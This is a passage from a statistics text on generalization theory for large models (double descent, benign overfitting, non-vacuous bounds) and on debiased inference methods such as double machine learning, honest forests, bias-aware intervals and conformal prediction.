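The worst case may also be far from the data at hand. The bound of 0.023 for 1,000 predictors allows for the largest variance that losses between 0 and 1 can have. If every candidate were a classifier with a true error of 1 per cent, the measured errors would vary much less, and a similar calculation with the normal distribution would put them all within about 0.004 of that value. Sharper inequalities that use the variance of the loss recover much of this difference. But methods designed for the worst case can also help in ordinary cases. In Catoni's experiments with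 100 to 2,000 observations from mixtures of two or three normal distributions, his estimators sometimes narrowed confidence intervals by more than 25 per cent.

The guarantees are weakest for the most flexible models. For large neural networks, the standard bounds on classification error usually exceed 1, the largest possible error.

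## Do the tradeoff and the bounds explain very large models?

Early experiments with neural networks agreed with the bias-variance tradeoff. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits in 16-by-16-pixel images, after flipping each pixel with probability 0.2 to make the task harder. For most network sizes, they drew 50 training sets of 200 digits, trained a network on each, and measured bias and variance from the outputs on 600 other digits. As they added hidden units, bias fell and variance rose.

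They concluded that a network flexible enough to learn anything has such high variance that it needs far too many examples, so learning a complex task is "essentially impossible" unless its designers build in the right assumptions. They also call these assumptions biases, a broader use of the word. They argued that faster hardware would not help, because the shortage is of data. As an example, they gave a nearest-neighbour method a measure of distance that ignores shifts and small distortions of a digit. This method did much better than both the network and a nearest-neighbour method that compared images pixel by pixel.

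The variance unexpectedly dipped in the largest networks, which had up to 24 hidden units. Geman and colleagues thought the likely causes were incomplete convergence and stopping the training early.

### Networks that fit random labels

By 2016, successful image classifiers often had far more parameters than training cases. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether existing theory could explain why they worked. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 images for training, and replaced every training label with a random one. That left nothing to learn. They then trained standard networks on these labels without changing any settings. For a network with 1.65 million parameters, the results were:

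| Training labels | Regularisation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Random cropping and weight decay | 100% | 89.05% |
| True | None | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | None | 100% | 9.78% |

Weight decay is a ridge penalty on the network's weights, and random cropping trains the network on altered copies of the images. Turning both off lowered test accuracy by only about three percentage points, so neither explains why the network predicts well. On ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95.2 per cent of the random labels.

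Bounds based on the size of a class are uninformative for these networks. The networks can fit almost any labels, so their Rademacher complexity for the zero-one loss is close to its maximum of one half. The bound on the true error is then about 1, and no classifier's error rate can exceed 1 anyway. The VC bound is uninformative for the same reason.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains a further difficulty that arises when labels are noisy. Suppose even the best classifier is wrong on 10 per cent of cases. A network that fits its training data exactly has a training error of zero and a true error of at least 10 per cent, so the gap between them is at least 10 percentage points, however large the sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's bounds on that gap shrink toward zero as the sample grows, so they cannot apply to such a network.

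### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, studied what happens as a model grows past the *interpolation threshold*, the smallest size at which it can fit its training data exactly. They took 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, computed $N$ random wave-like functions of the pixels, and ran least squares on these features. When several sets of coefficients fitted the data exactly, they chose the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

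As $N$ increased, the test error first traced the U-shape of the textbooks. It peaked at $N = 10{,}000$, where the number of features equals the number of cases and the classifier had no predictive ability at all. Then it fell again and ended below the lowest point of the U. Infinitely many features, which a kernel method can handle, gave the best accuracy of all. Belkin and colleagues call this pattern *double descent*. They also found it in random forests and in a neural network trained on 4,000 digits. With ten outputs per digit, that network's threshold was at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units. (Others had seen similar peaks long before, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites work from as early as 1989.)

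The same count may explain the dip in variance reported in 1992. With 200 digits and ten outputs, the threshold would be 2,000 parameters, which a network reaches between seven and eight hidden units. The network with 24 hidden units had about 6,400 parameters, so Geman and colleagues may have seen the start of a second descent. But they stopped training well before the networks had converged, so their own explanation could also be right.

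Double descent is less relevant to the largest models than its fame suggests. Belkin and colleagues point out that fitting ImageNet exactly may take about a billion parameters, more than many ImageNet networks had, and that the classical U-shaped curve is the better guide for such networks. Language models are an even clearer example. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is one parameter for every 37 tokens, even before we multiply the tokens by the tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so by this count the model is nowhere near fitting its training text exactly. If a company later fine-tunes it on a few thousand examples, however, it has far more parameters than it needs to fit those examples exactly.

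### Why the smallest exact fit can predict well

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) reproduces double descent in linear regression, without a neural network. With more features than cases, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. The *minimum-norm* solution is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Ridge regression approaches it as the penalty goes to zero. Gradient descent also finds it if the coefficients start at zero. Each step adds a linear combination of the training cases' feature vectors to the coefficients, so they remain such a combination, and the minimum-norm solution is the only exact fit of that form.

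A case with one training person shows why extra features can help. The person's outcome is 3, all of it noise. If the only feature has the value 0.1, an exact fit needs a coefficient of 30, and a new person with a feature value of 1 gets a prediction of 30. A second feature, with the value 1 for the training person, allows smaller coefficients. Any coefficients with $0.1b_1 + b_2 = 3$ fit exactly, and the smallest are $b_1 = 0.30$ and $b_2 = 2.97$. With 100 features that all equal 1, each coefficient would be only 0.03. If a new person's features are 1 or −1 at random, their contributions mostly cancel, and the prediction is typically about 0.3 away from the correct value of zero. The model still fits the noise exactly, but the noise now has little effect on other predictions.

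With $n$ cases and $p$ independent normal features of variance 1, the noise adds an expected squared error of

$$\sigma^2\frac{p}{n-p-1}\ \text{ if } p < n-1, \qquad \sigma^2\frac{n}{p-n-1}\ \text{ if } p > n+1.$$

Past the threshold there is also an error from the signal. The minimum-norm solution can recover only the part of the true coefficient vector that lies in the directions of the $n$ training cases. On average this is a share $n/p$ of its squared length. For 100 cases:

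| Features | Error from noise, in units of $\sigma^2$ | Share of the signal missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | infinite | 0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 9% |
| 200 | 1.01 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

The error from noise peaks at 100 features because only one exact fit exists there, and it has to match the noise even in directions along which the cases barely differ. Beyond the peak, choosing the smallest solution shrinks each coefficient's estimate to an average of $n/p$ times its true value, so variance falls and bias rises. In this example the shrinkage is far too strong, because all the features are equally important and there are too many to learn from 100 cases.

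An exact fit to noisy data predicts much better if a few features matter and very many hardly do. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when such a fit predicts almost as well as possible, which is known as *benign overfitting*. In the paper's setting, the directions that are unimportant for prediction must far outnumber the cases.

Suppose there is one important feature $x$, along with $m$ irrelevant features that each have a small variance $s^2$. If $m$ is much larger than $n$, the irrelevant features of any two cases are almost orthogonal, and their squares sum to about $\lambda = ms^2$ in every case. The minimum-norm coefficient on $x$ is then approximately

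$$b = \frac{\sum x_iy_i}{\sum x_i^2+\lambda},$$

which is the ridge estimate with penalty $\lambda$, although nobody imposed a penalty. The irrelevant features absorb whatever $x$ leaves unexplained. For a new case, this absorbed noise adds a squared error of about

$$\frac1m\sum(y_i-bx_i)^2.$$

Suppose there are 100 cases, the noise variance is 1, the true coefficient on $x$ is 1, and the squares of $x$ sum to 100. The model also includes 10,000 irrelevant features, each with a variance of 0.0001. Then $\lambda = 1$, and the coefficient on $x$ shrinks by 1 per cent. The noise absorbed by the irrelevant features adds about 0.01 to the squared error, and the uncertainty in $b$ adds another 0.01. The model fits every noisy outcome exactly, yet its expected squared error on a new case is about 1.02, close to the unavoidable minimum of 1.

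Belkin and colleagues believe something similar happens in more complicated models. When they fitted ten data points with 40 random features and then with 4,000, the scaled length of the coefficient vector fell from 695 to 159 and the curve became smoother. But *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that normal and non-normal data can give very different results when the "smallest" solution is the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values, as in the lasso. Theorems about the sum of squares therefore may not apply to neural networks, because training may favour solutions that are small by a different measure.

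### Is the tradeoff refuted?

Belkin and colleagues quote a standard textbook as teaching that a model with zero training error is overfit and will typically predict poorly, advice that is plainly unreliable now. These experiments could also be read as showing that the classical tradeoff is wrong. However, *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), a thesis subtitled "Textbooks Need an Update", warns against judging the tradeoff by test error alone. Test error and bias can keep falling while variance is still rising, so a researcher has to measure bias and variance separately, as Geman and colleagues did.

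The other reading is that the tradeoff survives and the number of parameters is a bad measure of complexity. Since noise adds $\sigma^2p/n$ to the error of ordinary least squares with fixed features, we can define a model's effective number of parameters as $n/\sigma^2$ times the error that noise adds on new cases. By this measure, the regressions in the table with 10 and 1,000 features both have about 11 effective parameters, and the one with 10,000 features has about one. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) similarly argues that, for several of the methods that Belkin and colleagues studied, plotting test error against an effective number of parameters restores the U. Sterkenburg and colleagues note, however, that the paper does not address deep learning.

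*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) extends the second reading to neural networks. Wilson argues that a flexible model predicts well if it has a *soft inductive bias*, a preference for some solutions over others that rules none of them out. His example is a polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty that grows with the power of $x$. On three regression problems, it did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15 at every sample size he tried. The penalised polynomial stays simple when there is little data and uses the higher powers with more data if they help.

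For linear regression, the second reading seems clearly right, since the table shows bias rising as variance falls past the threshold. For deep networks, it is not yet fully established. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern the size of a *class* of models, while the newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the single model that training finds. They know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to good prediction. Simplicity also depends on how one describes a model. The functions $\sin(\alpha x)$, for example, have just one parameter, yet their VC dimension is infinite.

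### Bounds for compressed models

Wilson thinks an old bound comes close to filling this gap. The proof for 1,000 candidate predictors gave each candidate an equal share of the failure probability $\delta$. An analyst can instead give candidate $h$ a share $\delta P(h)$, where the weights $P(h)$ sum to at most 1 and do not depend on the data. The same proof then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $h$ at once,

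$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The list of candidates can now be infinite. One option is to make the weights $P(h)$ larger for models that compress to a smaller file, so that $\ln(1/P(h))$ is at most $C\ln 2 + 2\ln C$ for a file of $C$ bits. The 1.65-million-parameter network from the random-label experiment takes up about 53 million bits at 32 bits per weight. With 50,000 training images, the bound would add 19 to its training error, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. If the network compressed to 8,000 bits without losing accuracy, the bound would add only 0.24. The bound adds less than 1 only if the file is under about 18 kilobytes, or 0.09 bits per weight.

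This bound concerns a single model and holds for any weights fixed in advance. An analyst who gave short codes to bizarre functions would get equally strong guarantees for those functions, so the bound doesn't favour simplicity itself. Short codes lead to tight bounds only because there are few of them. Weights that favour small files help if networks trained on real data happen to compress well, but the theorem doesn't explain why they would.

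The related *PAC-Bayes* bounds apply to a model drawn at random from a distribution $Q$. They replace $\ln(1/P(h))$ with the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $Q$ from $P$, which is small if the $Q$ chosen after seeing the data is close to the prior weights $P$. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy used one to obtain a *non-vacuous* bound, meaning an error bound below the error rate of random guessing, for a small network on MNIST with weights drawn at random from $Q$.

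Language models have far more training data, which loosens the limit on file size, but their tokens are not independent and their loss has no upper limit. Wilson cites extensions by Lotfi and colleagues that handle both problems and give non-vacuous bounds for models with billions of parameters. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), these results cover compressed versions of the models. The bound for Meta's LLaMA2 applies to a copy with 2 bits per weight and need not hold for the original.

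*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the number of parameters with a measure based on how many internal features a model uses. Its bounds are on the average loss in bits per token:

| Model | Calibration sample | Measured loss | Bound | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
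| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

Three of the four bounds beat a random guess, but they are at least about twice the measured loss, which is a large gap because loss is logarithmic. At its measured loss of 7.37 bits, GPT-2 Small typically gives the correct next token about 300 times the probability that a uniform guess would, while the bound of 14.84 bits guarantees only 1.7 times. Both models are very small by 2026 standards.

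Learning only a prompt while the model stays fixed can give tighter guarantees. If an analyst chooses among all 20-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000, with equal prior weight on each prompt and 100 labelled examples, the bound adds 1.05 to the training error. If the prior favours natural-sounding prompts, so that the chosen one needs only 3 bits per token, the bound adds 0.47. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses such informative priors to get non-vacuous bounds from little data. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the approach to training on tasks with checkable answers.

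All of these bounds assume that new cases come from the same source as the data used to compute them. A bound on next-token loss is therefore little help in predicting whether a language model can solve a kind of problem that is rare in its training text, which is the ability most people want explained.

### Bias and variance over repeated runs

Researchers have also started using the decomposition to describe how a finished model fails. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put each question to the same model at least 30 times. They define bias as the distance from the model's average answer to the right one, and variance as the spread between runs. Classical variance instead measures the spread between models trained on different samples. A model that gives the same answer every time therefore has zero variance here, even if training on a different sample would have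 changed that answer. In tests with Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer. In larger Qwen3 models, that share was smaller on easy questions and, less clearly, larger on the hardest. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object that the share can rise because a model improves. On multiple-choice questions, a model that picks the right answer eight times out of nine has almost no bias, so its share is 1, the maximum. A model that picks the same wrong answer eight times out of nine has a share of 0.125. They reanalysed the hardest fifth of one set of questions using four other measures of inconsistency. In each of three model families, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest.

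## How can valid intervals be recovered when they are needed?

A policymaker who wants a confidence interval for a programme's effect can still use machine learning, as long as the bias in the predictions has little effect on the final estimate. If the effect is larger, the analyst can widen the interval to allow for the bias. A caseworker who wants an interval for one applicant's earnings has an easier task, because past applicants' outcomes show how large the prediction errors are.

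### How a biased prediction spoils an estimate

Suppose nobody had assigned training at random, and people with low past earnings had received more of it. The analyst then has to adjust for past earnings and other features. The *partially linear model* does this without assuming that the adjustment is linear:

$$Y = \theta D + g(X) + \varepsilon, \qquad D = m(X) + V.$$

Here $Y$ is a person's later earnings, $D$ the amount of training, $X$ the features and $\theta$ the effect of training, which is the estimand. The noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero for every combination of features and training, and $V$ is the part of $D$ that the features can't predict. The functions $g$ and $m$ are *nuisance functions*, which the analyst needs only in order to estimate $\theta$.

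Estimating $g$ with a forest or a lasso, subtracting the fitted $\hat g(X)$ from $Y$, and regressing the remainder on $D$ gives a biased estimate of the effect of training. Shrinkage pulls $\hat g$ toward the average, so it is too high for people with low past earnings, and subtracting it makes their remainders too low. Because these people received the most training, the estimated effect is also too low.

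Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, work out the size of this bias. If the analyst fits $\hat g$ on separate data, the estimate of $\theta$ is off by about

$$\frac{E\big[m(X)\,(g(X)-\hat g(X))\big]}{E[D^2]}.$$

Suppose there are 10,000 people, $m(X)$, $V$ and $\varepsilon$ each have mean zero and variance 1, and $\hat g$ is typically off by 0.1. If its errors are proportional to $m(X)$, the estimate of $\theta$ is off by 0.05, or seven times its standard error of 0.007. With more data, the bias grows relative to the standard error, because the error of a one-feature kernel regression shrinks like $n^{-2/5}$, more slowly than the standard error. With a million people, the bias would be about eleven standard errors.

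### Double machine learning

The repair that Chernozhukov and colleagues propose is to predict the treatment as well as the outcome, which is why they call it *double machine learning*. The analyst computes $\hat V = D - \hat m(X)$ for each person and estimates

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \hat V_i\,\big(Y_i-\hat g(X_i)\big)}{\sum_i \hat V_i D_i}.$$

Write $\Delta_g$ and $\Delta_m$ for the errors of $\hat g$ and $\hat m$. Then $\hat V = V - \Delta_m$, and $Y - \hat g(X) - \theta D = \varepsilon - \Delta_g$, so the numerator of the estimation error $\hat\theta-\theta$ is a sum of

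$$(V-\Delta_m)(\varepsilon-\Delta_g) = V\varepsilon \;-\; V\Delta_g \;-\; \Delta_m\varepsilon \;+\; \Delta_m\Delta_g.$$

The first term is ordinary noise, which averages to zero and gives $\hat\theta$ its normal distribution. The second and third also average to zero, because $\Delta_g$ and $\Delta_m$ depend only on the features, and the features predict neither $V$ nor $\varepsilon$. Only the product of the two errors remains, so the bias is at most the typical size of $\Delta_m$ times the typical size of $\Delta_g$, divided by the variance of $V$.

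Statisticians call an expression like $\hat V(Y-\hat g(X)-\theta D)$ a *score*. Its average is zero at the true $\theta$ when the nuisance functions are the true ones. The score is *Neyman orthogonal* if small errors in those functions leave that average unchanged to first order. Least squares already works this way. According to *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025), regressing $Y$ and $D$ separately on the other features, and then regressing the $Y$ residuals on the $D$ residuals, gives exactly the ordinary least-squares coefficient on $D$.

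In the example with 10,000 people, two errors of 0.1 now produce a bias of at most 0.01, which is one standard error of $\hat\theta$. The bias was seven standard errors before, but a bias of one standard error still lowers coverage to 83 per cent. If both errors shrink exactly like $n^{-1/4}$, a larger sample doesn't help. With a million people, each error would be 0.032 and their product 0.001, which is again equal to the standard error. So if the two errors shrink at the same rate, they must both shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$ for the bias to become negligible.

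This requirement is weaker than the naive estimator's, but it is not always met. If $g$ and $m$ have two bounded derivatives and no other known structure, the best possible rate is fast enough only with up to three features. With four features, the errors shrink exactly like $n^{-1/4}$, and with more they shrink more slowly. Smoothness alone is therefore not enough for the eleven features in the job-training data. The lasso meets the requirement if the coefficients are sparse enough. Ahrens and colleagues cite similar theorems for some neural networks and forests, but warn that many of these theorems don't apply to standard software with default settings.

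One error can be large if the other is small enough. If $\hat m$ is off by 0.01 and $\hat g$ by 0.5, the bias is at most half a standard error. In a randomised experiment the analyst knows $m$ exactly, so $\Delta_m$ is zero and even a very inaccurate $\hat g$ adds no bias.

### Cross-fitting

The terms $V\Delta_g$ and $\Delta_m\varepsilon$ average to zero only if the errors of the fitted functions are unrelated to the noise of the people they are applied to. Fitting a flexible method to those same people violates this condition. Chernozhukov and colleagues give a contrived example in which $\hat g$ is correct except that it is shifted a small fraction of the way toward each person's own outcome. If this fraction is a tenth and the analyst knows $m$ exactly, subtracting $\hat g$ from $Y$ instead of $g$ leaves nine tenths of $\theta D + \varepsilon$, because $Y - g(X) = \theta D + \varepsilon$.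 The treatment effect therefore shrinks by a tenth along with the noise. When $\theta$ is 1, the estimate averages 0.9, which is about ten standard errors too low in a sample of 10,000.

*Cross-fitting* prevents this the way cross-validation prevents an optimistic error estimate. The analyst divides the people at random into, say, five folds, and fits $\hat g$ and $\hat m$ for each fold on the other four. The sums in $\hat\theta$ still include everyone. If both fitted functions are accurate enough, the usual standard error formula is as valid as it would be if the analyst had known $g$ and $m$.

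Ahrens and colleagues show the value of cross-fitting in an example with 1,000 observations and 200 candidate instrumental variables, only six of which matter. All their estimators use orthogonal scores. When they used boosted trees, which add up many small trees, without cross-fitting, the estimates were off by 0.37 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.037, and none of the 1,000 confidence intervals contained the true value. Cross-fitting reduced the average error to 0.02 and raised coverage to 96 per cent, but it also increased the standard deviation to 0.108.

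### Naive and corrected estimates compared

A second simulation by Ahrens and colleagues imitates a study of whether access to a 401(k), an American workplace pension plan, increases household wealth. They take the features of 9,915 real households and simulate access and wealth 10,000 times, with a true average effect of about $6,889. They use random forests to estimate the nuisance functions.

For a yes-or-no treatment like this one, one naive approach predicts each household's wealth with and without access and averages the difference. The other weights each household by one over the estimated probability of its actual access status, then compares the weighted average wealth of the two groups. The orthogonal score combines them by starting from the predicted difference, adding the weighted prediction errors for households with access, and subtracting those for households without.

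| Estimator | Cross-fitting | Bias (dollars) | Standard deviation (dollars) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome predictions only | Yes | 595 | 606 | 83.4% |
| Weights only | Yes | 756 | 842 | 85.1% |
| Orthogonal score | No | 142 | 619 | 91.1% |
| Orthogonal score | Yes | 47 | 627 | 94.5% |

The first estimator has a bias of 0.98 standard deviations. Under the formula for off-centre normal estimates, that implies coverage of 83.5 per cent, almost exactly what the simulation found. Its intervals were off centre, so they missed the true value too often even though Ahrens and colleagues gave both naive estimators their true standard deviation, which a real analyst wouldn't know. The correction raises the standard deviation by only 21 dollars, so here it also reduces the mean squared error.

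Results from real data can be less stable. In a study of how hospital admission affects out-of-pocket medical spending, Ahrens and colleagues compared 176 treated with 228 untreated observations. Five random divisions of the data into folds gave estimates between $3,204 and $3,486, a range of about 30 per cent of a standard error. They recommend repeating the procedure and reporting the median. The method used to estimate the nuisance functions mattered more. For the same group's spending one survey wave later, random forests gave an effect of $937 (standard error $434) and simple parametric models with the same score gave $2,534 (standard error $422), and nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth.

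Double machine learning removes only the bias that comes from estimating $g$ and $m$. If motivation affects both training and earnings, and the data don't record it, the interval will be centred on the wrong number.

### The debiased lasso

The lasso needs a similar repair when an analyst wants intervals for its coefficients. In 2014 three groups of statisticians published versions of the *debiased lasso*, which adds a correction to the lasso estimate $\hat\beta$:

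$$\hat\beta^{\,d} = \hat\beta + \frac1n M X^{\mathsf T}(y - X\hat\beta).$$

The residuals $y-X\hat\beta$ still contain some of the signal that shrinkage removed, and the matrix $M$ converts it back into coefficients. Let $\hat\Sigma = X^{\mathsf T}X/n$. Substituting $y = X\beta+\varepsilon$ gives

$$\hat\beta^{\,d}-\beta = \frac1n M X^{\mathsf T}\varepsilon + (I-M\hat\Sigma)(\hat\beta-\beta).$$

The first term is centred on zero and approximately normal. The second is the remaining bias. If there are fewer features than cases and none are redundant, the analyst can set $M = \hat\Sigma^{-1}$, and the bias disappears. The corrected estimate then equals the least-squares estimate, so the correction removes all of the lasso's shrinkage.

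With more features than cases, $\hat\Sigma$ has no inverse and the analyst must approximate one. Zhang, Ye and Li (2026), in *Bias-Aware External-Model-Assisted Inference in High-Dimensional Regression*, use a construction by Javanmard and Montanari. For each coefficient $j$, it finds the vector $m$ that minimises $m^{\mathsf T}\hat\Sigma m$ while keeping every entry of $\hat\Sigma m$ within a tolerance of about $\sqrt{\ln p/n}$ of the corresponding entry in column $j$ of the identity matrix. The minimised quantity determines the variance of the corrected estimate, and a larger tolerance allows more bias in exchange for lower variance. The interval is $\hat\beta^{\,d}_j \pm 1.96\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{m^{\mathsf T}\hat\Sigma m/n}$.

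The remaining bias is at most the tolerance times the sum of the lasso's absolute errors. If only $s$ of the $p$ coefficients are nonzero, that sum is of order $s\sigma\sqrt{\ln p/n}$, so the bias is of order $s\sigma\ln p/n$. It is negligible next to a standard error of order $\sigma/\sqrt n$ only if

$$s \ll \frac{\sqrt n}{\ln p}.$$

With 10,000 cases and 20,000 features, the right-hand side is about 10. Good predictions need only $s \ll n/\ln p$, a far weaker condition. If 100 coefficients are nonzero, $s\ln p/n$ is about 0.1. Ignoring constants, the lasso's average squared prediction error is then about a tenth of the noise variance, so it can still predict well. But 0.1 is also about ten standard errors for a single coefficient, so the interval could be useless.

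Zhang, Ye and Li extend the debiased lasso to studies that have few measured outcomes but also have predictions from an outside model, such as a large language model. The usual method for such data, *prediction-powered inference*, fits a regression to the model's predictions for many unlabelled cases, then uses the labelled cases to estimate the model's error and subtracts it. They show that if the predictions are a linear function of the features, this method gives the same estimate as ordinary least squares on the labelled data, however good the outside model is. If that function has coefficients $\beta_f$, the regression on the predictions returns $\beta_f$, and the estimated error is $\beta_f$ minus the least-squares coefficients from the labelled data. Subtracting this error from $\beta_f$ leaves only the least-squares coefficients.

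Their alternative fits a lasso to the labelled and machine-labelled cases together and then debiases it. It treats the outside model's apparent bias as a noisy measurement and shrinks the correction by an amount chosen from the data. If the outside model is uninformative, the method reduces to the debiased lasso for the labelled cases. Under their sparsity and sampling conditions, the outside model's accuracy affects the width of the intervals but not their coverage.

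### Honest forests

A regression tree has an additional source of bias because it uses the same outcomes to choose its splits and to compute the averages in its leaves. Suppose the outcomes are pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and a tree can isolate any of 100 separate groups of 25 people. Each group's average has a standard deviation of 0.2, but the highest of the 100 averages is typically about 0.5. A tree that selects this group and reports its average will predict about 0.5 when the correct prediction is 0.

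Wager and Athey (2018) remedy this by making the trees *honest*. For each tree, they draw a random subsample of the data and divide it in two, using one half to choose the splits and the other to compute the leaf averages. In the example, the selected group's expected average among new people would be zero.

Honesty removes the bias from selection, but a leaf still averages over people who differ from the person whose outcome the analyst wants to predict. Wager and Athey make this second bias negligible by letting the subsamples grow with the data, so that the leaves cover ever smaller ranges of the features. They prove that the forest's prediction at a given point is then asymptotically normal and centred on the truth, if the true function is smooth enough and every split leaves a minimum share of the cases on each side. They also provide a standard error for the prediction.

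A forest that gives valid intervals converges slowly. The theorem behind these intervals requires the subsample size to grow faster than a power of the sample size $n$, and with ten features this power is about 0.986 even in the most favourable case. Taken literally, this means that with 10,000 people each tree would need a subsample of about 8,800. Trees grown on such similar data are highly correlated, so averaging them reduces the variance very little. A smaller subsample gives narrower intervals, but the theorem no longer guarantees that they are centred.

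### Intervals that allow for bias

An analyst can also leave the bias in the estimate and make the interval wide enough to cover it. Suppose an estimate is normal, and its bias is at most $t$ standard errors in either direction. Simply adding the largest possible bias to each end gives $1.96+t$ standard errors. That is wider than necessary, as Armstrong and Kolesár point out, because the bias can't be positive and negative at once. The right multiplier $c$ solves

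$$\Phi(c-t)-\Phi(-c-t) = 0.95.$$

| Largest bias, in standard errors | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 3.64 |

If kernel regression estimates a function with a bounded second derivative, and the bandwidth minimises the worst-case squared error, the row for 0.5 applies and the multiplier is 2.18.

In the kernel example with a true curve of $x^2$ and 1,000 cases per unit of $x$, the best bandwidth was 0.40 and the standard deviation 0.106. The bias-aware interval extends 0.23 in each direction. The traditional alternative, *undersmoothing*, uses a smaller bandwidth to make the bias negligible and keeps the usual multiplier of 1.96 standard deviations. Halving the bandwidth would be enough, but the interval would then extend 0.29 in each direction. Armstrong and Kolesár prove that the undersmoothed interval also shrinks more slowly as the data grow. A third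 method subtracts an estimate of the bias and includes the uncertainty in that estimate in the standard error. Bias-aware intervals are about 30 per cent shorter than the intervals this method produces.

To compute the largest bias, the analyst must state in advance how sharply the true curve can bend. If the second derivative is twice the stated limit, the bias can reach a full standard error, and the multiplier of 2.18 gives only 88 per cent coverage. Undersmoothing makes a similar assumption without stating it, because at any given sample size its intervals keep their coverage only if the curve's bending stays below some limit. Armstrong and Kolesár recommend using knowledge of the subject to set the limit and reporting results for several values. They reanalysed a study of how help with applying for Head Start, an American preschool programme, affected child mortality, and found much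 more uncertainty than originally reported unless they assumed that the true curves were nearly straight.

Researchers now use the same idea for biases unrelated to smoothing, such as when two groups might have followed different trends even without a policy. Freeman (2026), in *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals*, calculates how much this limits the ability to detect real effects. Suppose an analyst can't rule out a bias of up to 500 dollars in either direction. Even in an enormous sample, an estimate of 400 dollars could then come from a true effect of 900 dollars or of zero, so the interval has to include zero. Freeman calls the range within twice the bias bound, here 1,000 dollars on each side of zero, the *dead zone*. No valid procedure can guarantee to detect an effect in this range more often than its false-alarm rate.

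In kernel regression the dead zone narrows as the data grow, because the bias bound shrinks along with the standard error. But with a fixed bound of 500 dollars, the dead zone stays at 1,000 dollars however much data the analyst collects. Freeman recommends reporting the dead zone next to the interval. This seems sensible, since a reader could otherwise mistake an interval that includes zero for evidence of a small effect.

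### Conformal prediction

For the caseworker's question, there is a method that works with any predictor, however biased. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed *conformal prediction*, and its simplest version takes four steps. With the job-training data:

1. Fit any predictor $\hat f$ to 245 of the 445 people.
2. Compute the absolute prediction error for each of the other 200.
3. Sort these errors and call the 191st smallest $q$. In general, with $n$ held-out people and a target of $1-\alpha$, use the error at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
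4. For a new applicant with features $x$, report $\hat f(x)\pm q$.

The proof assumes only that the new applicant and the 200 held-out people are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as with independent draws from one population. The applicant's error is then equally likely to hold any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. The interval contains the applicant's earnings whenever that error is among the lowest 191, which happens with probability at least 191/201, or 95.02 per cent.

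The guarantee holds at any sample size and for any distribution of earnings, so the extreme skewness that made the textbook prediction interval untrustworthy does not invalidate this one. A bad predictor has large errors on the held-out people, which makes $q$ large and the interval wide. The guarantee fails if new applicants come from a different population.

The 95 per cent is an average over applicants and over possible held-out samples. Suppose 80 per cent of applicants have steady earnings, and the interval covers 99 per cent of them. It could then cover only 79 per cent of the rest and still reach 95 per cent overall. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman showed in 2014 that, for continuous features and without further assumptions, a method that guarantees 95 per cent coverage at every $x$ must produce intervals of infinite expected length. Coverage also depends on which people are in the held-out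 sample used to set $q$. Across samples of 200 people, it has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points.

Conformal intervals cover new outcomes, not parameters. Even with unlimited data, the caseworker's interval would remain thousands of dollars wide, because individual earnings vary that much. Conformal prediction gives the policymaker no interval for the effect of training, because nobody's individual effect is ever observed, so there are no errors to rank.

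### No interval is short for every truth

Ideally, an interval for a curve at a point would be narrow when the curve is nearly flat and wide only when it bends. In the kernel example, an analyst who knew that the curve was flat within a distance of 1 could average 2,000 cases and report an interval of ±0.13 instead of ±0.23. An analyst who didn't know this might want to let the data choose between the two intervals.

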